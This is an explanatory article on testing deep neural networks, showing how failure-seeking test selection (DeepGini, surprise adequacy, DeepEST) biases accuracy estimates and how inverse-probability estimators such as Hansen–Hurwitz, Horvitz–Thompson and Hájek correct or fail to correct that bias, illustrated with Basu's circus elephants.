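# Finding a neural network's failures versus estimating its accuracy: why failure-seeking tests can give worse estimates

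## Two uses of a labelling budget

A deep neural network learns its task from examples with correct answers, called labels, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A network that classifies images gives each possible class a probability and predicts the most probable class. Inputs from real use have no labels, so a person has to look at an input and decide the correct answer to find out whether the network got it right.

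Labelling is slow and often needs an expert. Several annotators typically cross-check each label (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*), and medical images need people with medical training. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, the image collection ImageNet, which took more than 49,000 workers about nine years to label. Running the network on an input costs very little by comparison. A tester therefore usually has a large pool of inputs, the network's output on every one of them, and enough money to label a few hundred.

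A tester can spend a labelling budget on finding inputs the network gets wrong or on estimating how often it is right. The two purposes interfere with each other. Tests chosen because the network is likely to fail them contain a higher share of errors than usual, so their pass rate understates its accuracy. A standard correction removes this bias on average, but a single corrected estimate may still be further from the truth than one from a plain random sample. Whether it is depends largely on how well the tester can predict which inputs will fail.

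### The set-up

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, describe the usual scenario. A trained network is about to go into use, and the tester has an operational dataset, a large pool of N unlabelled inputs that represents real use. The tester selects n of these inputs for people to label. In most experiments n is 200. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, also use 200, because budgets of about this size balance labelling cost against statistical reliability. They prefer a fixed number to a percentage of the pool because the expert's time is the scarce resource. For a network that detects security holes in source code, the expert may be a security analyst.

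A misprediction, or failure, is an input on which the network's output differs from the correct label. Write zᵢ = 1 if the network fails on input i and zᵢ = 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then

θ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N

and accuracy is 1 − θ. This is the notation of Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*; their 2021 paper used θ for accuracy, which can trip up anyone comparing the formulas. The network does not change during the test and every input has one correct label, known or not. So θ is a definite number, which the tester could obtain by labelling the whole pool, and chance enters only through the choice of inputs. It is also a number about the pool. If real use drifts away from the inputs collected there, even a perfect estimate of θ describes the wrong thing.

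### Repair and release

Developers want failures because they can study them and retrain the network on them. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost c to each label and a value v to each fault found, so a label that confirms a correct prediction costs c and returns nothing. The tester should stop once the number of faults found per label falls below c/v. If a fault is worth five labels, testing should continue as long as at least one label in five reveals a fault. In their experiments, 9–31% of the labelling budget was enough to find 65–84% of the faults.

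Developers deciding whether to release a network may instead need to know whether it meets a minimum accuracy they have set, say 93%. For this purpose, a label that confirms a correct prediction is evidence just as much as one that reveals an error, and a tester who avoids such labels leaves out most of what the network does.

In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) formally define fault detection and performance estimation, and the two aims look almost opposite. Fault detection means choosing the n inputs on which the network's accuracy is lowest, while performance estimation means choosing those on which its accuracy is closest to its accuracy on the whole pool. If n is 200 and the pool holds at least 200 failures, the ideal set for fault detection is 200 inputs that the network gets wrong. Software engineers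 had long distinguished the two activities for conventional programs, calling them debug testing and operational testing.

In practice, the same team tends to need both to find failures and to estimate accuracy. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) ran a handwritten-digit classifier through eight rounds of 1,000 unlabelled images each. From the fourth round on, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 to imitate a change in real use, and true accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 70.0%. An automatic check detected the drop and triggered human labelling, which gave an accuracy estimate of 71.3%. They then retrained the classifier with the same labelled images, and by the seventh round its accuracy was 88.8%. The labels served both purposes, but the budget was generous, at 500 labels for a pool of 1,000 images.

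A count of failures is only a rough measure of what a developer gains. Many mispredictions can share one cause, so Zhang and colleagues also grouped them into clusters, each meant to represent a separate fault. On IMDb film reviews, with a simple linear model and budgets that averaged 125 labels, one failure-seeking method found 123 mispredictions in 2 clusters, while random selection found about 21 in 4 clusters. Finding the most mispredictions also did not produce the best data for retraining. Across 22 classification settings, retraining on that method's selections lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while retraining on the selections of a method that found far fewer failures raised it by 4.37 points. Much of the gap comes from two settings with Android apps, where the failure-seeking method lowered accuracy by 23 and 28 points. Without them, its average gain is a little over 2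 points, still less than the other method's.

### What a random sample gives

The baseline for either purpose is simple random sampling, in which every input has the same probability of selection. The share of failures among the n labelled inputs is an unbiased estimate of θ, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals θ.

Its typical error follows in two steps. A single random draw comes out as 1 with probability θ and as 0 otherwise, and the variance of such an outcome is θ(1 − θ). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical spread of the estimate over repeated samples, is the square root of the result:

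standard error = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

If a network gets 500 of a pool of 10,000 inputs wrong, θ is 5% and accuracy is 95%. With 200 random labels, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.0154, or 1.54 percentage points. This formula assumes draws with replacement, so the same input can come up twice. Without replacement, the variance is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), which lowers the standard error to 1.53 points here. The size of the pool therefore hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, and reducing it to half a point would take about 1,900.

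*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes the plain random estimate as unbiased but typically high in variance, which can lead to wrong release decisions. Suppose a network is released if it passes at least 93% of 200 tests. A network with a true accuracy of 95% would be rejected by chance about 8% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 91% would be released about 20% of the time.

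Random sampling is an inefficient way to find failures because it finds them only as often as they occur. The expected number of failures is nθ, which is 10 in the example, and the other 190 labels go to inputs the network handled correctly. More accurate networks yield fewer failures. In the 2021 experiments of Guerriero and colleagues, 200 random labels found an average of 57 failures for a network with 70.5% accuracy, 12.6 for one with 93.6%, and 1.9 for one with 99.05%. With small budgets, 18 of 30 random samples for the most accurate of these networks contained no failures, so it appeared to be perfect.

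The scarcity of failures also hurts the estimate, at least for anyone who cares more about failures than successes. At 95% accuracy, a standard error of 1.54 points is almost a third of the failure rate. For the network with 99.05% accuracy, the standard error at 200 labels is 0.69 points, against a failure rate of 0.95%. A tester can then say that the network is very good but has only a vague idea of how often it fails.

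### Risk scores

A tester who wants to find more failures per label needs some indication of which inputs are likely to fail. A risk score is a number, computed without labels, that is meant to rise with the chance of a misprediction. Papers in the field also call it an auxiliary variable or a predictive feature. The network has already run on the whole pool, so the tester can score every input before labelling any.

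The simplest score uses confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its own prediction. Low confidence counts as high risk, so the score is one minus the confidence.

DeepGini, from the paper of the same name by Feng and colleagues, takes in all the class probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on:

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

This score is the probability that two random draws from the network's output distribution would name different classes. An output of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 0.34 and one of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64, so annotators label the second input first. The score is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and it peaks when all classes are equally likely. Ranking 10,000 images of handwritten digits by this score took only 0.45 seconds.

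Confidence and DeepGini use only the network's final output. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, instead used the values that the network's neurons take on as it processes an input. The list of these values is the input's activation trace. Kim and colleagues called an input surprising if its trace was unlike those from training, and they expected surprising inputs to be harder to classify. They measured surprise in two ways.

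Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training traces around the new trace, so a trace with few training traces nearby gets a high score. For classifiers, LSA compares the new input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class, because an input can be ordinary overall but unusual for its predicted class.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) divides one distance by another. The first is the distance from the new input's trace to the nearest training trace in the predicted class. The second is the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class. If the first distance is 2 and the second is 4, DSA is 0.5. Later papers, including *DeepSample* and the study by Asgari and colleagues, describe the second distance as starting from the new input. If the new trace is halfway between the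 two training traces, that version gives 1 instead of 0.5, so DSA values from different papers may not be comparable.

All of these scores are guesses, and they miss different failures. Li and colleagues separate ambiguity, where two classes are both plausible for an input, from atypicality, where an input looks unlike the training data. Scores based on ambiguity catch errors near the boundary between classes but miss inputs that the network classifies confidently without support from its training. Scores based on atypicality catch many of those inputs but overlook errors near the boundary. Whichever score the tester picks, it will mark some failures as safe, and even a small number of these confident mispredictions can badly distort an estimate.

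### The example with a flagged region

Now suppose the tester has a risk score for each of the 10,000 inputs and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. Suppose also that 400 of the 500 failures are among the flagged inputs.

| | Inputs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged region | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| All other inputs | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

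The numbers are invented, but real scores can concentrate failures to a similar degree. Zhang and colleagues tested a small network with 94.86% accuracy on 10,000 handwritten digits, using budgets that averaged 125 labels. Random selection found 6.75 mispredictions on average, while DeepGini found 68.75, more than half of the inputs it selected.

In the example, a random sample of 200 inputs would contain about 20 from the flagged region, including 8 failures, and 180 from outside it, including 2 failures. If the tester instead drew all 200 at random from the flagged region, about 80 would be failures, but the sample would miss all 100 failures outside the region.

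## Selection bias: why a raw pass rate is not an accuracy

A tester who wants many failures but also wants to cover the rest of the pool might draw 160 of the 200 tests at random from the flagged region and 40 from outside it. The 160 flagged tests yield about 64 failures. The other 40 yield fewer than one on average, since only 1.1% of inputs outside the region fail. About 136 tests pass, so the raw pass rate, the share of selected tests that the network gets right, is about 68%, while the network's true accuracy is 95%.

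The 27-point gap comes from the choice of tests, because flagged inputs make up 10% of the pool but 80% of the sample. Every label is correct, and the gap is not due to bad luck. This is an example of selection bias, in which the way of choosing the sample moves the average of an estimate, over many repeated samples, away from the true value.

Its size follows from the selection probabilities. Write πᵢ for the chance that a given draw picks input i. The expected share of failures in the sample is π₁z₁ + π₂z₂ + … + π_N z_N. Simple random sampling sets every πᵢ to 1/N, which makes this sum equal to θ. For any other scheme, the expected failure share differs from θ by

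bias = (π₁ − 1/N)z₁ + (π₂ − 1/N)z₂ + … + (π_N − 1/N)z_N

Only failures contribute, because z is zero for every other input. In the example, a flagged input has an average probability of 0.8/1,000 = 0.0008 per draw, eight times what simple random sampling would give it. The 400 flagged failures account for 32% of the selection probability, and the 100 failures outside the region account for 0.2%. Failures therefore have 32.2% of the selection probability but make up 5% of the pool, so the failure rate is 27.2 points too high and the pass rate is 27.2 points too low.

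Unequal selection doesn't bias the pass rate if it is unrelated to failure. A tester who drew images with even file numbers twice as often as the others would almost certainly still get a pass rate that is right on average. A risk score is useful because it is related to failure, so the better the score, the more selecting by it distorts the raw pass rate.

### Bias and noise

More labels reduce sampling noise, which the standard error measures, but they don't change the bias as long as the tester keeps drawing tests the same way. The table continues the example with larger budgets. The tester draws without replacement and takes 80% of the tests from the flagged region until that region runs out, at 1,250 labels.

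| Labels | Average raw pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67.8% | 2.9 points |
| 800 | 67.8% | 0.9 points |
| 1,250 | 67.8% | 0.1 points |
| 2,500 | 83.3% | 0.1 points |
| 5,000 | 91.1% | 0.1 points |
| 10,000 | 95.0% | 0 |

The pass rate starts to rise only after the tester has labelled every flagged input and moves on to the others. It reaches 95% when the tester has labelled the whole pool, which makes an estimate unnecessary.

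With 1,250 labels, repeated tests would agree to within a fraction of a point, but all of them would be 27 points too low, so their agreement is not evidence that the result is correct. The usual margin of error does not account for this bias either, because it measures only noise. For 136 passes in 200 tests (68%), the margin is about 6.5 points either way, and the true accuracy of 95% is far outside that range.

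The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, a rule Guerriero and colleagues use in their 2021 paper. With 200 labels in the example, the mean squared error is 2.9² + 27.2², and its square root is 27.4 points, almost all of it due to bias. For a plain random sample of the same size, the typical error was 1.53 points.

### Labelling from the top of a ranking

The tester in the example still draws at random within each region, but many failure-seeking methods use no randomness. DeepGini, as Weiss and Tonella (2022) describe it in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, orders the inputs by decreasing score, and the tester labels them from the top until the budget runs out. Testers can use the surprise scores of Kim and colleagues in the same way. Feng and colleagues intended DeepGini to help testers label and analyse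 as many misclassified inputs as possible in limited time, and this ordering suits that purpose. For a given network and pool, the method picks the same 200 inputs every time, so the pass rate has no sampling noise and all of its error is bias.

An estimate that weights each failure in inverse proportion to its selection probability can correct the bias of the 80/20 draw, but not the bias of a top-ranked list. Weighting uses the failures in the sample to represent similar ones outside it. With a top-ranked list, the top 200 inputs have a selection probability of 1 and the other 9,800 have a probability of zero, so no sampled input can represent the 9,800.

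Suppose the top 200 contain 90 failures. Then θ could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the network is correct on every other input, to 98.9%, if it fails on all of them. Two pools could have identical top 200s but very different failure rates among the remaining inputs. Any formula that uses only the 200 results would give the same answer for both pools, so it would be wrong about at least one. Labelling further down the list narrows the range but does not remove the problem.

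The tester could assume, for example, that failures become steadily rarer as the score falls, and extrapolate from the labelled inputs to the rest. The estimate's accuracy would then depend on that assumption, which labels from the top of the list cannot test, because the inputs that would contradict it are confident mispredictions near the bottom. It is safer to give every input a known, nonzero chance of selection, as the 80/20 draw does.

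Some methods designed to estimate accuracy also lack this safeguard. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues leave two of them, PACE and DeepReduce, out of their comparison. PACE sorts the inputs into clusters and picks representative ones from each. DeepReduce looks for a small subset that resembles the whole pool in how it activates the network's neurons. Neither uses probabilistic sampling, so neither guarantees an unbiased estimate, though their estimates may often be close to the truth.

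### Fifteen methods compared

Zhang and colleagues measured how far off pass rates can be in practice. They compared 15 selection methods in 30 settings, each pairing a network with a pool of test inputs. The inputs were handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps to classify as harmful or harmless, and road images for predicting a steering angle. In 17 of the settings, half of the pool consisted of inputs that differed from the network's training data, such as corrupted images or inputs altered to fool the network.

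Zhang and colleagues gave each method budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels and averaged the results, so their failure counts are out of an average of 125 labels. They ran randomized methods three times and the others once. They measured estimation error as the absolute difference between the network's accuracy on the selected inputs and its accuracy on the whole pool.

Geometric diversity selects a set of inputs whose features are as varied as possible. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, recommended it as a guide for testing because it was much more closely related to fault detection than measures of neuron coverage. DeepEST, from the 2021 paper by Guerriero and colleagues, looks for failures but has its own formula for estimating accuracy.

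The table shows averages over the 22 classification settings.

| Method | Mispredictions per 125 labels | Share of labels | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 15.6 | 12.5% | 1.97 points |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 12.6% | 2.19 points |
| DeepEST | about 43 | about 34% | 22.68 points |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 47% | 35.87 points |
| DSA | 105.1 | 84% | 73.07 points |

The methods that found the most failures have the largest errors. Random selection gives a fair estimate of the failure rate in these pools, about 12.5%. Subtracting that from the other methods' failure shares leaves an excess of about 22 percentage points for DeepEST, 35 for DeepGini and 72 for DSA, each within about 1.5 points of the reported error. An exact match is unlikely because averaging over four budgets gives the pass rate from 50 labels as much weight as the one from 200.

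The eight steering settings also show that DeepEST's pass rate is about right when it does not select too many failures. In these settings, DeepEST used the likelihood-based surprise score, which hardly helped it find failures. It found 38.9 large steering errors per 125 labels, against 38.3 for random selection, and its estimation error was also close, at 1.95 points against 1.6.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that testers should select diverse inputs to estimate performance, and they count random selection among the methods that encourage diversity. Geometric diversity estimated accuracy nearly as well as random selection, but in the classification settings it also found almost the same number of failures as random selection. A tester therefore seems to gain little from using it either to estimate accuracy or to find failures. Selecting 200 inputs in every setting of a dataset took an average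 of 144 seconds with geometric diversity and 0.06 seconds with random selection.

Selection can also make a network look better than it is. One of the methods chooses inputs to activate as many different neurons as possible. On a film-review classifier with 85.47% accuracy, it found an average of 0.75 failures in 125 labelled inputs, which gives a raw pass rate of over 99%. Random selection found 18 failures. When deciding whether to release a network, overestimating its accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it, because a weak network would pass.

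Biased pass rates can also rank networks in the wrong order, as they did for the three digit classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same 10,000 images. The last column is calculated from their failure counts.

| True accuracy | Failures DSA found per 125 labels | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 94.86% | 45.25 | 64% |
| 96.79% | 78.5 | 37% |
| 98.68% | 59.75 | 52% |

The least accurate network has the highest pass rate because DSA was worst at finding its failures. The size of the bias depends on how well the score finds a particular network's failures, so a tester cannot correct every pass rate by the same amount.

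### What the DeepEST figure measures

DeepEST's error of 22.68 points is the surprising result in this study, because DeepEST is supposed to give good estimates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it selects too many mispredicted inputs, which makes its test set unrepresentative. The test set is unrepresentative, but Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to oversample failures and then correct for this with a weighted estimate. Zhang's explanation therefore depends on whether the 22.68 points include that correction.

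Zhang and colleagues appear to use the raw pass rate as their accuracy estimate. They define estimated accuracy as the accuracy on the selected set, and the errors they report are close to those the raw pass rate would give. In their first setting, a small digit classifier with a true accuracy of 94.86%, DeepEST found an average of 38 failures in 125 labels. That is a raw pass rate of 69.6%, which is 25.3 points too low, and the reported error is 25.57 points. For the classifier with 98.68% accuracy, 34.75 failures give a gap of 26.5 points, and the reported error is 26.35.

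One setting allows a check that does not depend on averaging over budgets. On a pool of digits in which half the images were altered to fool the network, every input that DSA selected was a misprediction, so the raw pass rate was zero at every budget. An error calculated from that rate should equal the network's accuracy on the pool, 50.06%, and the reported error is 50.06 points. In the only other setting where DSA selected nothing but failures, the accuracy and the reported error differ by a tenth of a point. DSA has no correction, so this confirms how Zhang and colleagues calculated DSA's error but not that they calculated DeepEST's the same way.

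Their test with larger budgets is more direct evidence. For one film-review classifier, they raised the budget to between 500 and 1,000 labels, six times as many on average. The error of random selection fell from 4.12 to 1.29 points, while DeepEST's fell only from 24.17 to 22.28. If DeepEST's error had been sampling noise, six times the labels should have cut it to about 10 points. The small drop suggests bias, which adding labels does not reduce.

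In the original DeepEST experiments, Guerriero and colleagues tested a digit classifier of the same design, also with 98.68% accuracy, using 200 labels. DeepEST found 37.6 failures with DSA as its risk score and 65.1 with confidence, so the raw pass rates would have been about 17 and 31 points below the true accuracy. With the correction, DeepEST had 0.85 and 0.63 times the precision of random sampling, where precision is one divided by the mean squared error. Random sampling has a standard error of 0.81 points for a network this accurate at 200 labels, so DeepEST's typical error was roughly 1 point. Zhang and colleagues report an error of 26.35 points for what seems to be the same kind of network.

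The published definition and results suggest that the DeepEST figure is an uncorrected pass rate, but checking this would require the code that Zhang and colleagues used. If it is uncorrected, the 22.68 points measure how much bias DeepEST's correction has to remove. The criticism by Zhang and colleagues would still apply to some other methods designed for estimation, such as cross-entropy sampling. That method is designed to select a set that resembles the pool, and its estimate is the raw pass rate, as Guerriero and colleagues note in *DeepSample*. Its error in the steering settings, 10.03 points against 1.6 for random selection, is therefore a fair measure of its performance there.

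## Unbiasedness: what reweighting corrects and what it does not promise

Weighting each failure by the inverse of its selection probability makes the estimate from the 80/20 draw unbiased. This means it is correct on average over all the samples the tester could have drawn, but the estimate from the one sample the tester has can still be wrong.

### Right on average

An estimator is a rule that turns any possible sample into a number, and an estimate is the number it gives for one sample. The statistician Debabrata Basu defined unbiasedness in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011). An estimator is unbiased if the average of its estimates over all possible samples, weighted by the probability of drawing each sample, equals the true value for every state the population could be in. Here the population is the operational dataset, and its state is the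 pattern of failures z₁, z₂, …, z_N.

The condition "for every state" rules out estimates that are right only by luck. For example, a tester who ignored the labels and always reported a failure rate of 4% would be exactly right about pools with that rate, but this rule is biased because it is wrong about all other pools.

How close an estimate usually comes to the truth is a separate matter, which the root mean squared error (RMSE) measures. The rule for the mean squared error follows from splitting the error of a single estimate into two parts, where m is the average of the estimate θ̂ over repeated samples:

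θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(θ̂ − m)(m − θ). The cross term averages to zero, because m − θ is a constant and θ̂ − m is zero on average. This leaves

RMSE² = variance + bias²

An unbiased estimator has zero bias, but its variance can be any size. The table applies four rules to the running example, where the true failure rate is 5%.

| Rule | Bias | Standard error | RMSE |
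|---|---|---|---|
| Always report 4% | −1 point | 0 | 1 point |
| Label one random input, report 0% or 100% | 0 | 21.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Failure share in 200 random inputs | 0 | 1.54 points | 1.54 points |
| Raw failure share in the 80/20 sample | +27.2 points | 2.9 points | 27.4 points |

The second rule is unbiased but useless. The first rule gives the closest estimate for this pool, but it would be 11 points off for a pool with a 15% failure rate, and the tester would have no warning.

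### The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator

For draws with replacement, the standard correction is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which Guerriero and colleagues use in *DeepSample*. Start with a single draw that picks input i with probability πᵢ. If the input fails, count the draw as 1/(Nπᵢ), and if it passes, count it as zero. In both cases the count is zᵢ/(Nπᵢ). To average it over all possible draws, multiply each count by its probability:

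π₁ × z₁/(Nπ₁) + … + π_N × z_N/(Nπ_N) = (z₁ + … + z_N)/N = θ

Each probability appears once as the chance of the draw and once in the denominator of the count, so it cancels. A failure that is eight times as likely to come up as under simple random sampling counts one eighth as much when it does. Averaging n such draws leaves the expected value at θ, so the estimator is

θ̂ = (1/n) × the sum of zᵢ/(Nπᵢ) over the n draws

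With πᵢ = 1/N every failure counts as 1, and the formula becomes the ordinary failure share.

Suppose each of the 200 draws in the running example goes to the flagged region with probability 0.8 and to the rest of the pool with probability 0.2. A flagged input has πᵢ = 0.8/1,000, so a flagged failure counts as 0.125. An input outside the region has πᵢ = 0.2/9,000, so a failure there counts as 4.5. On average, the sample contains 64 flagged failures, which contribute 8 to the weighted total, and about 0.44 failures from outside, which contribute 2. Dividing the total of 10 by the 200 draws gives 5%, the true failure rate.

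Samples contain an average of 0.44 failures from outside the flagged region, and nearly two samples in three contain none. With 64 flagged failures, a sample with none from outside gives an estimate of 4%. One failure from outside raises the estimate to 6.25%, and two raise it to 8.5%. The estimates average 5% because many are somewhat too low and fewer are too high. Reweighting has removed a bias of 27 points, but the standard error is 1.54 points, the same as for a plain random sample.

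### Drawing without replacement

Testers usually prefer not to label the same input twice. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a course text, recommends the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator for draws with replacement and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for draws with or without it. Horvitz–Thompson uses the inclusion probability pᵢ, the chance that input i ends up anywhere in the sample:

θ̂ = (1/N) × the sum of zᵢ/pᵢ over the distinct inputs in the sample

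The proof resembles the one above. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the sample includes input i and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then the sum of Iᵢzᵢ/(Npᵢ) over the whole pool. The average of Iᵢ is pᵢ, which cancels the pᵢ in the denominator and again leaves θ.

If the tester takes exactly 160 of the 1,000 flagged inputs and 40 of the 9,000 others, the inclusion probabilities are 0.16 and about 0.0044, and the weights are their inverses, 6.25 and 225. Such a weight is usually read as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents (Strief and Meeden, *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*). So 64 sampled failures among the flagged inputs stand for 400 flagged failures in the pool, which happens to be the true number. A single sampled failure among the other inputs stands for 225, although only 100 exist there.

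Many other unbiased estimators exist for the same sampling plan. Basu's essay shows how to build them. Before labelling, the tester writes down a guess aᵢ for each input, such as an estimated chance of failure. The estimate is the average of all the guesses plus a weighted correction from the labelled inputs:

θ̂ = (a₁ + … + a_N)/N + (1/N) × the sum of (zᵢ − aᵢ)/pᵢ over the sample

This estimate is unbiased however bad the guesses are, as long as the tester fixes them in advance. If every guess is right, the correction is zero in every sample and the estimate has no error. In the running example, with simple random sampling, guesses of 0.4 for flagged inputs and 0.011 for the others would cut the standard error from 1.54 to about 1.3 points.

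Basu concluded that no unbiased estimator can have the lowest variance for every possible population. For any set of guesses about the population's values, some unbiased estimator has no error when those guesses are exact. An estimator that was best for every population would have to match all of these, so it would never have any error, which is impossible without labelling the whole pool. A tester therefore has to choose among unbiased estimators on other grounds, mainly which prior information to trust.

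### Inputs with no chance of selection

The cancellation in both proofs fails if an input's probability of selection is zero. Survey statisticians rule this out in their definition of probability sampling, which requires every member of the population to have a known and positive chance of inclusion (Brewer, 2014, *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*). For a failure rate, the condition matters only for inputs the network might get wrong, since an input it gets right adds nothing to the sum. But the tester doesn't know in advance which inputs the network will get wrong.

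As with a top-ranked list, weighting cannot correct for failures that the tester had no chance of drawing. If the pool of N inputs contains K such failures, the Hansen–Hurwitz and Horvitz–Thompson estimates of the failure rate are too low by K/N on average, and the corresponding accuracy estimates are too high by the same amount.

A tester can break the condition without noticing. The simplest unequal-probability method in *DeepSample* selects each input with a probability equal to its risk score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the score is one minus the confidence, an input with a confidence of exactly 1 has zero probability of being selected.

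In theory this should not happen, because softmax, the last step of most classifiers, turns the network's raw class scores into probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to 1.0 once the leading class's raw score is about 17 above the others. In 16-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 8 is enough. Highly confident networks can reach such leads on many inputs, including some they get wrong.

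The two surprise scores have a milder version of the problem. For classifiers, Guerriero and colleagues rescale them with min–max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score in the pool and divides by the range, so the input with the lowest score always gets a zero. Usually this affects only one input, so in a pool of 10,000 the bias is at most 0.01 percentage points. The published formulas don't prevent this zero, though the code may. For networks that predict steering angles, they add a whole number to every score, which almost always keeps the lowest one above zero.

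Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,000 unflagged inputs in the running example have a confidence of exactly 1, and 30 of them are failures. A tester who draws inputs in proportion to one minus the confidence would never draw these 3,000, so the estimated failure rate would average 4.7% instead of 5%. That gap is small next to the noise from 200 labels, but the tester can't know this from the sample. As far as the tester can tell, any number of the 3,000 could be failures, so the bias could be as large as 30 points.

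Because the scores are available for the whole pool, the tester can count the inputs that have no chance of selection before labeling any. That count determines the largest possible bias. Drawing a fixed share of the tests at random from the whole pool gives every input some chance of selection.

### Basu's elephants

Reweighting guarantees an unbiased estimate if every input has a positive probability of being selected, but the estimate can still be absurd. The best-known demonstration is a story from Basu's essay. The story also circulates separately as Basu (1971), *The Circus Example*.

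A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer says he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that a hand-picked sample cannot give an unbiased estimate. As a compromise, they agree to choose the elephant at random, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49.

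The draw picks Sambo, and the owner again wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50. The statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which divides Sambo's weight by 99/100, so the estimated total for all 50 elephants is barely more than the weight of Sambo alone. The owner asks what the estimate would have been if the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest of the herd. The statistician admits that it would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight, and loses the job.

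Invented weights show how the rule can be unbiased. Suppose the herd weighs 200 tonnes and Sambo weighs 4, so the other elephants also average 4 tonnes. In 99% of draws the estimate is 4.04 tonnes, and in the remaining 1% it averages 19,600 tonnes. The overall average is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200 tonnes, which is the true total, but the RMSE is nearly 2,000 tonnes. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out that the unbiased estimate is far from the true total in every possible sample. The owner's method might be biased by a few tonnes, but its estimate would be far closer to the total.

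The absurd weights come from selection probabilities unrelated to what the owner wants to measure. Sambo is 4,851 times as likely to be selected as any other elephant but weighs about the same. A tester has a similar problem when a risk score gives an input almost no chance of selection and the network turns out to fail on it.

### What other statisticians replied

The essay appeared with comments from other statisticians, which DasGupta's volume also reprints. J. C. Koop blamed the sampling plan, arguing that since the owner had a list of old weights, the statistician should have made each elephant's selection probability proportional to its old weight. If all the elephants had grown by the same percentage, dividing any elephant's current weight by its selection probability would give the exact total, so the variance would be zero. V. P. Godambe likewise argued that the story leaves out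 the link between inclusion probabilities and prior knowledge.

This defence fits failure-seeking tests fairly well. A tester who draws inputs in proportion to a risk score is following Koop's advice, with the score in place of the old weights. Basu's answer was that the advice is only as good as the numbers used to set the probabilities. If the trainer mentions that Jumbo has been on hunger strike for ten days, the old weights are a poor guide to Jumbo's current weight, and a formula based on them does not account for the hunger strike.

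Basu also thought it contradictory that the units a surveyor most wants to avoid get the largest weights. This is less strange for a tester, because a low selection probability means that labeling the input is unlikely to reveal a failure. If the label does reveal one, the tester learns something about a large part of the pool that the sample barely covers.

G. A. Barnard warned against discarding methods that had worked well in practice just because they clearly don't apply in one case. Basu himself accepted random selection as a protection against unknown biases. If the owner had to rely on the trainer to name three elephants, the trainer might think first of the ones refusing to eat, so the owner would do better to ask for a random choice.

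Brewer later proposed choosing the estimator by sample size. An estimate based on a model of the population, like the owner's, makes sense when the sample is small, as with the circus's sample of one. Unless that model is exactly right, Horvitz–Thompson is more efficient beyond some sample size. A tester with 200 labels is somewhere in between, and which estimator is better depends on how unequal the weights are.

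### The Hájek estimator

Jaroslav Hájek's reply kept the statistician's sampling plan but changed the formula. He proposed dividing each sampled elephant's present weight by its selection probability and adding up the results, doing the same with the old weights, and multiplying the ratio of the two sums by the herd's old total. He wrote that this "would save the statistician's circus job". With one elephant in the sample, the selection probability cancels. Suppose the herd weighed 180 tonnes three years ago. If the sampled elephant is Sambo, who has grown from 3.6 to 4 tonnes, the estimate is 180 × 4/3.6 = 200 tonnes. The estimate is also 200 tonnes if it is Jumbo, who has grown from 5.4 to 6 tonnes.

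Without old weights, the same idea gives what is now called the Hájek or self-normalised estimator. For a failure rate it is

θ̂ = (sum of zᵢ/pᵢ over the sample) / (sum of 1/pᵢ over the sample)

The denominator is an estimate of the pool size N. Although N is known, dividing by this estimate instead can cancel a good deal of noise, because the numerator and denominator both rise when a sample happens to contain too many inputs with large weights.

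For draws with replacement, the tester can use πᵢ in place of pᵢ. Suppose that, in the running example, 165 of the 200 draws fall in the flagged region, where 66 inputs fail, and 35 fall outside it, where none do. This is an ordinary sample, only five draws from the expected split. The Hansen–Hurwitz failure rate is 66 × 0.125/200 = 4.1%, which implies an accuracy of 95.9%. If the tester instead estimates accuracy directly by applying the weights to the 134 passes, the result is (99 × 0.125 + 35 × 4.5)/200 = 84.9%.

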